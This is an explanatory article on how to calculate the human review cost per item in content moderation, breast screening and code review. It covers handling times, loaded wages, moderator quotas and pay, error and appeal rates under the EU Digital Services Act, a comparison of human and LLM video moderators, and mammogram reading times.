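# What human review costs per item in content moderation, radiology and code review

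## How the cost of checking one item is calculated

The review cost per item is what an organisation spends on reviewers' time to reach one decision about a social media post, a medical scan or a change to a program. Reviewers in all three fields handle very large numbers of items, nearly always one at a time, and people have measured how long the work takes, what it costs and how many mistakes reviewers make. Managers use the cost per item to plan staffing, and economists have begun to use it in models of which decisions to hand to an AI system and which to have a person check.

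### What the reviewers do

In content moderation, one item is one post or video, and a moderator decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual sequence. Software compares each new post with databases of known illegal material and blocks the copies. Everything else goes live, and a moderator sees a post only if a user reports it or a classifier (a program trained to recognise likely violations) flags it. The post then waits in a queue, often still visible to the public. The moderator removes it, leaves it up or, if the case is hard, passes it to a more experienced colleague, and may later handle an appeal.

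In British breast cancer screening, two people read every mammogram (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). The readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or consultant radiographers, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In arbitration, a further reader or a panel makes the final decision. Some centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, and others do so whenever either reader wants a recall. One item is one examination, which in standard screening consists of four X-ray images.

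In code review, one item is one proposed change to a program, called a pull request or a diff, however many rounds of review it goes through. A colleague reviews the change before it joins the main codebase. According to Google's published account of its own practice, the author uploads the change, then one or more reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". The change also needs approval from an owner of that part of the codebase and from someone certified in the programming language, though one person can often fill all three roles.

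### Building the formula

The calculation starts with handling time, the minutes or seconds a reviewer actively spends on one item. Organisations usually take it from event logs, which record when a reviewer opened an item and when they made a decision. These logs can have gaps. *Cost analysis of venous stent reconstruction*, a hospital costing study, filled them with staff interviews and used the timestamps where the two disagreed. The average has to be the mean, because multiplying it by the number of items gives the total time. If nine posts take 10 seconds each and a tenth takes 15 minutes, the median is 10 seconds but the mean is 99 seconds.

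The next step is to calculate what an hour of a reviewer's time costs the employer, which is more than the wage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026. Wages and salaries made up $32.82 of that and benefits the rest, so the employer's cost was 43% above the wage. For part-time workers the difference was only 25%, which matters if a review team relies on them. Supervision, training and tools are additional costs.

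Reviewers are also paid for time spent in meetings, breaks and training, so the cost of those hours has to be spread over the hours they spend reviewing. Kaplan and Anderson's *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* made this adjustment part of a general accounting method that hospital researchers have since adopted. *From centralized DRG costing to decentralized TDABC*, a Danish study of hospital accounting, gives the example of a fictional physician who costs 1,000,000 kroner a year and is at work for 1,725 hours, which comes to 580 kroner an hour. Deducting 20% of the hours for meetings and other activities raises the cost of each remaining hour to 725 kroner. The 20% is a rule of thumb. *Cost of physiotherapy non-attendance at a metropolitan hospital in Australia*, a costing study of missed appointments, also used 20%, citing Kaplan and Anderson's recommendation, while the stent study used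 15%.

The loaded wage is the cost of a paid hour divided by the share of paid time spent reviewing. The American figures are per hour worked and already include the cost of paid leave, so deducting holidays when estimating the share would count them twice. The division only suits people whose job is reviewing. A programmer who reviews for five hours of a forty-hour week spends most of the other thirty-five writing code, and dividing by one eighth would count the cost of all that programming as a cost of review. For such a person, the right share is the part of the week spent on productive work of any kind.

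The last term covers items that need a second look: an escalated post, an arbitrated scan, or a code change that goes on to an owner for approval. Only some items get one, so the formula multiplies the cost of a second look by its probability. Second looks tend to be slow. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used timings from a 2005 study and allowed 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 for a single read. Warren and colleagues examined two London centres, where 3.9% of examinations went to arbitration under one centre's disagreements-only rule and 11.3% under the other's every-recall rule. On those timings, arbitration adds about 5 seconds to the average examination at the first centre and 15 at the second. Arbitration may also cost a different amount per second than a single read, since some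 screening services let radiographers read but not arbitrate.

Put together:

> review cost per item = handling time × (cost of a paid hour ÷ share of paid time spent reviewing) + probability of a second look × cost of a second look

In this invented example, a reviewer earns $20 an hour. Benefits, supervision, training and tools add $10, so a paid hour costs $30. The reviewer spends 75% of paid time on items, which makes the loaded wage $40 per hour of reviewing. Handling time is 90 seconds, which costs $1.00 at that wage. One item in twenty goes to a senior colleague for a second review costing $6.00, which adds an average of 30 cents per item. The review cost per item is $1.30, compared with 50 cents if only the 90 seconds and the $20 wage are counted.

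The formula leaves out the cost of a wrong decision. It can also count the same work twice, depending on how review time is defined. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, warns that "review time" sometimes means the time one reviewer takes to decide and sometimes the total time, including escalations and quality checks. A calculation that starts from the total should omit the second-look term, because the total already includes that work.

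### Figures that look alike

Elapsed time runs from submission to decision, and most of it is usually waiting. In the trial deployment that Kelly and colleagues ran in London, the median mammogram waited 2.08 days for its first human read. At a hypothetical loaded wage of $40 an hour, a 25-second read costs 28 cents. Applying the same wage to the 2.08 days would wrongly put the cost at about $2,000, because it would count the wait as paid work.

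Turnaround time is easy to mistake for review time when it is measured in hours. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that the average time from order to diagnosis held steady at 3.6 hours. The paper also calls this interval "reading time". For scans that showed a clot, the interval rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, which the paper treats as consistent with longer review of the findings that the AI had flagged. That may be right, but the interval also includes the wait for the scan and the wait in the radiologist's queue, so the extra 24 minutes may have been waiting time. Delay can have its own costs, such as further views of a harmful post or a programmer's idle time, but these are separate from the cost of the reviewer's time.

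Average and marginal cost differ because employers pay reviewers by the hour or the month, not by the item. In the invented example, the average item costs $1.30, but one more item adds almost nothing to the payroll if the team has slack. If everyone is fully occupied, the next thousand items may require overtime or a new hire, whom the employer must pay to train before they review anything. Similarly, a tool that removes a tenth of the items does not cut the wage bill by a tenth unless the employer also reduces reviewers' hours. Kaplan and Anderson's method reports unused capacity separately instead of folding it into a single average.

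Platforms often buy moderation from outside vendors. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* notes that these vendors run the facilities and manage the staff themselves. Their contract price therefore already includes much of what the formula adds to a wage. A vendor that charges $40 per hour of actual reviewing costs the same as the invented employee, whose $20 wage also comes to $40 after those additions. An analyst who mistook the vendor's $40 for a wage and doubled it in the same way would get $80. The formula errs in the other direction for volunteer moderators, on whom Reddit and Wikipedia rely. Because their wage is zero, it gives a cost of zero however many hours they work.

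Medical fees pose a similar problem, because the price an insurer pays for a procedure may be very different from what the work costs the hospital. For this reason, *Application of Time‐Driven Activity‐Based Costing for Protocol‐Driven Adult Open Airway Reconstruction*, a study of throat surgery, separates its modelled costs from charges and reimbursement.

### Counting the errors

The cost of a review should be reported with its accuracy, because a cheap review can miss many problems. Accuracy needs two measures, since a reviewer can miss a true problem or flag a harmless item. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items that the reviewer passes. The number of mistakes also depends on prevalence, the share of items that contain the problem. The table shows 1,000 invented items with a prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of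 80% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The reviewer judges 971 of 1,000 items correctly, but passing them all unread would give the correct result for 950. The reviewer wrongly flags only 2% of harmless items, but nearly a third of the flags are false alarms because harmless items are so much more common than harmful ones.

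The table also gives the cost per error averted, which is the cost of reviewing the batch divided by the net number of wrong decisions that review removes. With no review, all 50 problems get through. With review, there are 10 misses and 19 false alarms, or 29 mistakes in total. Review therefore removes 21 errors for $1,300 (at the $1.30 per item worked out above), or about $62 each. This result is sensitive to specificity. If specificity falls to 95%, there are about 48 false alarms, and the reviewer makes more mistakes than they prevent. The calculation also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which is often wrong. TSPA's guide accepts several false alarms for every miss when somebody faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

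Real prevalence can be far lower than 5%. A European Commission guideline table is based on an assumed prevalence of 0.7%, or seven breast cancers per 1,000 women screened. A single reader finds five of those seven cancers, and two readers with consensus or arbitration find six.

### Who decides what was correct

Every figure in such a table depends on a reference standard, the method of establishing which items really contained the problem. Changing the standard can alter an error rate more than any change in the reviewer. Kelly and colleagues tested one AI system on 115,973 mammograms, and it caught 91.3% of the 876 cancers that the original screening had found. When they added cancers found over the following 39 months, either through symptoms or at the next screening, the total rose to 2,001 and the system's sensitivity fell to 54.1%. The system had flagged about a quarter of the later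 cancers, some of which may not have been visible on the earlier images. The first human reader's sensitivity, measured against all 2,001 cancers, was 43.7%, which would look alarmingly low beside a figure from a study with a shorter follow-up.

The shorter standard also has a flaw, because it depends partly on the decisions of the readers being assessed. In Warren and colleagues' data, the two human readers together caught 100% of screen-detected cancers before arbitration. That result was almost guaranteed, because a cancer normally counts as screen-detected when one of them recalled the woman.

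Content moderation has no equivalent of the biopsy or follow-up scan that can show whether a radiologist was right. Platforms estimate error rates by having other staff re-check a sample of decisions, so an "error" is a disagreement with a second person applying the same written policy. If the policy is vague, two careful reviewers may disagree, and if both share a blind spot, the re-check misses the error. The rate of successful appeals is no more reliable, because a low rate may mean that the decisions were good or, as TSPA's guide points out, that users have given up appealing. In code review, a reviewer's mistake may be discovered only when the program fails, and Google's account describes the benefit of catching bugs as "imprecisely measured".

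### What a delegation model is

A delegation model is a formal model of whether a person does a task, an AI system does it alone, or the AI system does it and a person checks the result. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker weighs the chance of success against the effort. Delegating with a check requires time to check the result, plus time to redo the task whenever the AI has erred and the worker notices. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also gives each task one cost to automate and a separate cost to verify. To apply such a model to a real workplace, a researcher needs data on four inputs: the time that doing and checking take (handling time), the price of that time (the loaded wage), the AI's error rate, and the reviewer's chance of catching an error. The measured error rate is only as good as the reference standard used to identify errors.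 The chance of catching an error is the hardest input to obtain because it depends on the reviewer's sensitivity to the AI's mistakes in particular. A person who spots most tumours unaided may still miss the ones that an AI has labelled harmless. Huang and colleagues had no direct record of this chance in their radiology data, so they inferred it from the accuracy of the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician with the AI's output in view.

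## Content moderation: seconds, wages and mistakes per decision

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports both the cost and the accuracy of human reviewers on the same set of videos. The study comes from Zefr, a brand safety company, which checks online videos so that advertisers can keep their ads away from ones they don't want to appear beside. Professional reviewers labeled 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and six AI models then reviewed the same videos. The human reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video.

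The researchers drew 500 videos for each of three risk categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which a brewer, for example, has to avoid. Of the 1,500 videos, 823 were risky. Reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video and considered its title, thumbnail and sound. When they judged a video risky, they also recorded where the risk appeared, a step that a moderator removing a post might not need. The models received the same minute of material and a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol. A video was flagged if any answer was yes.

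Levi and colleagues scored people and models on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged videos that really were risky. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of risky videos that the reviewer flagged. The F1 score combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A reviewer with perfect precision who finds only a tenth of the risky videos scores 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.55.

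| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 65¢ |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8¢ |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 1.9¢ |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 | 1.9¢ |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7¢ |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 28¢ |
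| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 | 31¢ |

The scores are averages over the three categories, so they can hide a serious weakness in one of them. GPT-4o missed 36% of the risky videos about death, injury and military conflict, but only 8% in each of the other two. The Gemini models missed very little but raised many more false alarms. Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama flagged a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn-care company, as drug content. All six models also flagged a Japanese discussion of caffeine addiction as drug content.

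If the published scores hold for every video in each category, people made about 38 mistakes in 1,500 videos and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite made about 156, of which three-quarters were false alarms. Using people instead of the model would then cost about $8 for each mistake avoided.

The comparison probably favors the human reviewers. Their score comes from a senior colleague who re-checked a sample of their decisions, which the paper calls representative but does not give the size of. The models were scored against the final labels on all 1,500 videos, and most of those labels were the reviewers' own. Outside the re-checked sample, a model that was right when the reviewer was wrong would have been marked wrong. Within the sample, the senior colleague found such a case, a clip about a fictional serial killer that all six models had flagged and the reviewer had passed.

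However, the mix of videos helped the models because more than half were risky, which left few harmless ones to flag by mistake. Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless videos. If only 5% of videos were risky, that rate would produce more than three false alarms for every correct flag, while about seven in ten flags from human reviewers would still be correct.

Stronger models have since replaced all six, so the scores don't measure what AI can do today. In late 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI review had outperformed its human reviewers in some areas, according to Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes*. Zefr sells a service of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

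The 65 cents is hard to compare with other costs because Levi and colleagues calculated it by multiplying review time by an hourly rate, and published neither number. It would pay for 146 seconds of review at $16 an hour, or 60 seconds at $39 an hour.

### How many items fit into a shift

Moderators' accounts of their workload differ by a factor of 25. The highest workload was reported by moderators in India, whose employers routinely gave them about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, interviewed them for a study described in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern business school, gives the lowest workload. It draws on interviews with former Facebook moderators, two of whom, Christopher Gray and Valera Zaicev, worked in Dublin for an outside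 vendor, CPL Resources.

The table divides the 28,800 seconds of an eight-hour shift by the number of items.

| Source of the figure | Items per shift | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India | 1,500 | 19 |
| Gray, Dublin | 600–800 | 36–48 |
| Zaicev, Dublin, later target | 350 | 82 |
| Facebook's reported items divided by its moderators, 2020 | 200 | 144 |
| Former YouTube moderators' allegation | 100–300 | 96–288 |
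| Zaicev, Dublin, earlier target | 60–80 | 360–480 |

These figures are all time budgets, and moderators spend less time than that looking at each item. With an hour of breaks, the Indian figure falls to 17 seconds, in line with the 15 to 20 that Chatterjee gives. Gray recalled a prescribed average of 30 to 60 seconds per item, but 800 items at 60 seconds each would take more than 13 hours. A moderator would have had to average nearer 30 or 40 seconds to meet the target in a shift with breaks.

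Decision times vary partly because the items differ. Gray started on a queue of pornography and had to ignore each image, delete it or cover it with a warning. Zaicev reviewed possible threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics, in several languages, and had to know local slurs and political disputes. A video takes even longer if the moderator has to watch all of it.

Item type cannot explain the change in Zaicev's own workload. Zaicev first worked in Facebook's Dublin offices, with a target of 60 to 80 items a day, help from Facebook's regional experts and enough spare time to visit the gym. After a move to a building run by the vendor, the target rose to 350. Zaicev told Barrett that quality fell and that moderators under this pressure tended to leave up material that perhaps should have come down. One person's recollection is weak evidence of how much quality fell, but it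 does show that an employer can cut the time per item to less than a quarter by raising the daily target. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors do not enforce quotas and encourage reviewers to take as long as they need.

The figure of 200 items a day is a calculated average, not a target. In 2020, users and software reported more than three million Facebook items a day as possible violations, and about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. Dividing the first number by the second gives 200 items each. If each moderator worked five days in seven, about 10,700 were at work on any one day, and the average rises to 280. Adding Instagram's items would raise it further, while leaving out items that software settled without a person would lower it. The estimate supports the statement in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) that a typical moderator handles hundreds of items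 a day, but it is too rough to give a handling time per item.

High quotas also change which items people review. Chatterjee watched moderators through screen sharing and saw them pick the items they could judge quickly and leave complex cases waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. An average of 19 seconds under these conditions covers the easier part of the queue. The rest still needs review, or it stays online without a decision.

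### From hourly pay to cost per item

The simplest way to calculate the cost per item is to divide a day's pay by the number of items reviewed that day. A day's pay already covers breaks and meetings, so the result needs no adjustment for them. Most of the pay figures below come from Barrett and date from 2017 to 2020.

Gray's starting wage in Dublin in 2017 was €12.98 an hour, about $14 at the time. An eight-hour day cost $112, so at 600 to 800 items a day, each item cost 14 to 19 cents. Zaicev's pay is not public, but at Gray's wage each item would cost 32 cents under the 350-item target and $1.40 to $1.87 under the earlier target.

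Clifford Jeudy, a moderator in Tampa, Florida, earned about $16 an hour between 2017 and 2019, or about $128 for an eight-hour day. In 2020 Facebook promised its American contract moderators at least $18 an hour in most cities, $20 in Seattle, and $22 in New York, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some Facebook moderators in Hyderabad, India, started on 250,000 rupees a year in 2019. Barrett converts this to about $3,300, which is $13.20 a day over 250 shifts.

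| Place and year of pay | Pay per eight-hour shift | Items per shift | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, 2019 | $13.20 | 1,500 | 0.9¢ |
| Dublin, 2017 | $112 | 600–800 | 14–19¢ |
| Dublin, 2017 | $112 | 60–80 | $1.40–1.87 |
| Tampa, 2017–19 | $128 | 200 | 64¢ |
| Most US cities, 2020 minimum | $144 | 200 | 72¢ |
| New York, Washington, Bay Area, 2020 minimum | $176 | 200 | 88¢ |

The American rows use Facebook's worldwide average of 200 items because Barrett gives no quota for the American sites. At Gray's pace of 600 to 800 items, the $18 minimum would come to 18 to 24 cents an item. The Indian row combines a 2019 salary with a workload reported in 2025. Pay has presumably risen since 2019, so the true cost is probably a little higher.

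The most expensive item in the table costs about 210 times as much as the cheapest. Pay accounts for a factor of 8.5, since a shift cost $112 in Dublin and $13.20 in Hyderabad. The number of items reviewed per shift accounts for a factor of 25. A company estimating its cost per decision therefore gains more from measuring handling time accurately than from refining its wage estimate. For the same reason, combining an American wage of $18 an hour with an Indian handling time of 19 seconds gives a cost of about 10 cents, which may not describe any real workplace.

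If American vendors paid for benefits at the average rate for private employers, which adds 43% to the wage, the 72 cents would become $1.03. Many vendors probably spend less than that on benefits, but supervisors, office space and the vendor's profit also add to the price.

### Costs that the wage leaves out

Training adds to the cost of each item because new moderators earn wages before they review anything. Gray trained for eight days and stayed for nine months, so training added a little over 4% to the wage cost of each item he reviewed. That figure excludes recruitment, the trainer's wages and a beginner's slower pace. Facebook would not tell Barrett how quickly its moderators leave, but anecdotal evidence suggested that they rarely stay more than a year or two. Meta now describes several weeks of training for people who review allegedly illegal content, which would cost proportionally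 more if they left as soon.

Vendors also employ quality auditors, who re-examine a sample of each moderator's decisions, and moderators can dispute the results. Former moderators in Tampa told Barrett that these disputes led to shouting and occasionally to fist fights. A cost per item based only on moderators' pay and output excludes the auditors' wages, and it includes time spent on disputes only where they reduce the number of items a moderator reviews.

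There is more evidence that moderation causes psychological harm than there is about what that harm costs. Gray, who moved from moderating pornography to a queue that included killings and torture, developed insomnia and intrusive memories and was later diagnosed with a form of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In late 2019 and early 2020, the contractor Accenture asked staff at Facebook and YouTube sites to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to PTSD. These accounts establish that the risk is real, but not what share of moderators fall ill.

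One legal settlement puts a dollar figure on part of the harm. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to end a lawsuit on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former American moderators. Each was to receive $1,000 for medical screening, and those with evidence of serious harm could get up to $50,000. Before legal fees, that is at most $5,200 per person. This adds about 10 cents an item to a cost of 72 cents for someone who reviewed 200 items a day for a year, and 3 cents an item for someone who reviewed 700 a day. The settlement amount reflects what Facebook was willing to pay to end the case, which may be far from the cost of the harm. Moderators bear much of that cost themselves. According to Gray's own lawsuit, his employer's health insurance excluded mental health care.

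### How companies count moderators' mistakes

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that moderators were getting more than one decision in ten wrong. Barrett applies that rate to three million items a day and gets 300,000 mistakes a day. The total could be lower if people reviewed only some of the three million. The rate includes both posts that moderators wrongly removed and posts they wrongly left up.

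At about the same time, Facebook was asking its moderation sites for 98% accuracy. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, said they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. These scores measure something different from the error rate of one decision in ten. Auditors score the moderator's reason as well as the decision, so someone who rightly removes a post but picks the wrong reason from a long menu still loses a point. Moderators can also raise their scores by disputing errors. Jeudy estimated that he got two-thirds of his recorded errors overturned. A moderator marked wrong on 6% of decisions who gets two-thirds of those errors overturned finishes at 98%.

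Luck has a large effect on audit scores when samples are small. Suppose the standard is 98% accuracy and an auditor checks 100 of a moderator's decisions, so three or more errors is a failing score. A moderator whose true accuracy is 98% will fail about 32% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 95% will pass about 12% of the time. An employer who dismisses people based on one such sample will dismiss some who meet the standard and keep some who do not.

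A larger sample does not help when the auditor and the moderator read the rules differently. Gray once deleted an image of a baby lying limp beneath an adult's foot because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor found too little evidence that the baby was dead, recorded the deletion as a mistake and had the image restored.

Auditing a larger sample doesn't reveal shared blind spots either. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all Meta employees, point out in their theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who audit a moderation system share its rulebook, training and tools.

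The same mistakes can look common or very rare depending on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Particle News, summarising Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, gives precision of above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake, or about 53 million across the two platforms. The first rate is much lower because it divides mistakes by everything posted, most of which nobody ever questioned, rather than by removals.

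The 2025 figure of one in ten resembles Zuckerberg's from 2018 only by coincidence. His figure covered moderators' decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The 2025 figure covers only removals, most of which software makes, so it doesn't count harmful posts that stayed online.

### Staff and decisions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they employ, how many posts they remove and how accurate their automated systems are. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other pieces of user content in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and software made 81% of those removals without human involvement.

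The automated share was 99% for spam and 94% for nudity, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Moderators are left with posts whose meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, and these probably take longer to review than the average item did when people also handled spam.

Meta lists 635 reviewers for German, 343 for Italian, 135 for Polish, 3 each for Estonian and Latvian, and 1 for Maltese. These reviewers also cover Instagram. Spanish has 3,045 and Portuguese 2,154, but many of them handle posts from Latin America and elsewhere. About 4,600 more reviewers worldwide judge images and other material that needs no particular language. Meta's widely quoted total of 40,000 people working on safety and security includes many who do not review posts, so dividing items by 40,000 would greatly understate each reviewer's workload.

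TikTok has cut its moderation staff for the European Union by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to the trade news site Social Media Today. The company removed about 104 million items in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically. People were involved in the other 6 million or so removals, about 13 per moderator per working day. Removals are only a small part of moderators' work, because they also review posts that they decide to leave up, check samples and answer appeals.

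The cost per removal can be much higher than the cost per review, as in one of Facebook's queues. European users can file a formal notice that a post is illegal, and people review every notice except duplicates, to which Meta applies its original decision. Users filed about 654,000 notices in the first half of 2025, and Facebook removed or restricted the content in about 127,000 cases, or roughly one in five. At 72 cents a review, each removal or restriction would cost about $3.70, and claims of defamation or copyright infringement surely take longer to review than an average post. The median time to Facebook's first action was 9.2 hours, and the notice must have been in the queue for nearly all of it.

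The law requires an indicator of accuracy but does not define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues note. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If "confirmed" includes every removal that nobody appealed, the true accuracy could be much lower. Even if the reported figure is correct, the remaining 2.4% is about 2.5 million wrong decisions in six months.

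Meta's automation overturn rate is the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta also publishes rates for Facebook in 24 languages, all of them higher. They range from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1% and Spanish above 20%. The overall rate may be lower because it includes a lot of spam and other material that Meta rarely restores, while the language rates cover only posts written in an identifiable language.

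*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems of formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness in all eight platform reports it examined. The reports covered the second half of 2025 and were the first that had to follow a common European template. Some contradicted what the same company had submitted to the European Union's public database of moderation decisions. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their database entries described the same kind of decision as not fully automated. Any estimate of review cost depends on the split between human and automated work, which is therefore less certain than it appears from the percentages.

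### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. This figure doesn't measure the error rate across all moderation decisions, because users choose what to appeal. Someone who posted obvious spam is less likely to appeal than someone whose holiday photograph was removed.

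Facebook's European figures for the first half of 2025 show how misleading the success rate can be.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
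| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Spam | 10.94 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All removals | 23.80 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored 2.5% of its cybersecurity removals and the same share of its hate-speech removals, although the success rate of appeals makes the cybersecurity removals look far less accurate. Hardly anyone appealed a cybersecurity removal, but almost everyone who did won, while people appealed hate-speech removals often and usually lost. The true error rates could differ in either direction, because nobody knows how many wrongly removed posts went unappealed.

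The reversal rate tends to rise as the cases become more selective. Independent dispute bodies, which European users can appeal to outside the platform, overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content in the year to March 2026. In most disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not supply the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked its readers for examples of bad decisions by Facebook and sent the company 49 of them. Facebook admitted that 22 (45%) were mistakes. None of these percentages measures how likely a moderator is to be wrong on the next post.

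Appeals can provide a minimum for the number of wrong removals. Agarwal and colleagues reason that a platform concedes a mistake when it reverses a removal after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules. The number of mistakes must be at least the number of these concessions, however few people appeal and whatever their motives. In their invented example, a platform removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. If every reversal concedes a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures, but the platform still missed its target unless more than 36% of them are, because the remaining 64% is about 30,000, the number of wrong removals the promise allows. If the platform had reversed only 10,000, this would not show whether it met its target,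 because other mistakes might never have been appealed.

The minimum is valid only if the reversals come from the same removals counted in the denominator. The 3.3% in the table does not quite meet this condition because some of the restored posts were removed in an earlier period. Meta's 4.1% overturn rate comes closer because it is based on automated actions from one six-month period and reversals of those actions up to a month after the period ended. Meta warns that some posts are restored even though removing them was not a mistake, and that some mistaken removals are never reversed. The rate also covers automated actions, so it does not provide a minimum error rate for human moderators.

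The same reasoning applies to harmful posts that a platform leaves up. In the first half of 2025, people complained 1.94 million times that Facebook had left up posts they had reported, and Facebook then removed the content in about 190,000 cases, or 10%. Those reversals give a rough minimum for the number of violations that the first review missed. Calculating the moderators' sensitivity would require the total number of harmful posts, including those that nobody reported.

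## Radiology: minutes and money per reading

Radiologists in Norway and north-east England took about 40 seconds on average to read a screening mammogram, roughly twice as long as the moderators in India had for each post. Radiologists' time also costs far more than moderators' time. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pays around £110 an hour for a consultant radiologist. Published estimates of the cost of one mammogram reading range from about £1.50 to £25.

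To read an examination, the reader opens it, views the images, compares them with earlier images of the same patient, decides whether anything looks abnormal and records the result. In breast screening, the record can be as short as a score for each breast. For a hospital chest X-ray, the radiologist usually writes a report with a list of findings and an "impression", which is an opinion on what they mean. Studies of reading time often leave out one or more of these steps, so their results can differ even when the radiologists work at the same speed.

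### Mammograms and tomosynthesis

The largest set of timings comes from a trial in Bergen, Norway. *A randomized controlled trial of digital breast tomosynthesis versus digital mammography* (Aase, Holen and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, in which the X-ray tube moves through an arc and a computer reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices. Software timed each reading from when the radiologist entered the woman's ID to when they registered a result, so the times cover all five steps. The mean was 41 seconds for mammograms and 71 seconds for tomosynthesis. The researchers excluded readings of more than ten minutes, assuming the radiologist had been interrupted.

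In the Bergen data, radiologists took 33 seconds to read the mammograms of women attending for the first time and 43 seconds for returning women, who had earlier images on file. The difference is a rough estimate of how long it takes to compare images with earlier ones. The comparison may well take longer, because radiologists referred first-time attenders for discussion twice as often, which suggests that their images were harder to judge.

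*A comparison of reading times* reported a median of 17 seconds per mammogram. The researchers timed four consultant radiologists with a stopwatch and excluded the time needed to display the images and report on them. The median in Bergen, which included those steps, was 26 seconds. Tomosynthesis took about four times as long as a mammogram in the stopwatch study and about twice as long in Bergen. Opening a case and recording a result probably take a similar time with either technique, so excluding them makes the ratio larger.

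In *Every second counts*, Bristow, Potterton and Lunt (2011) timed 11 NHS readers in Gateshead on whole batches of images. Digital mammograms took 40 seconds each, close to the mean in Bergen. Timing a whole batch includes the short pauses between cases, which timing each case separately can miss.

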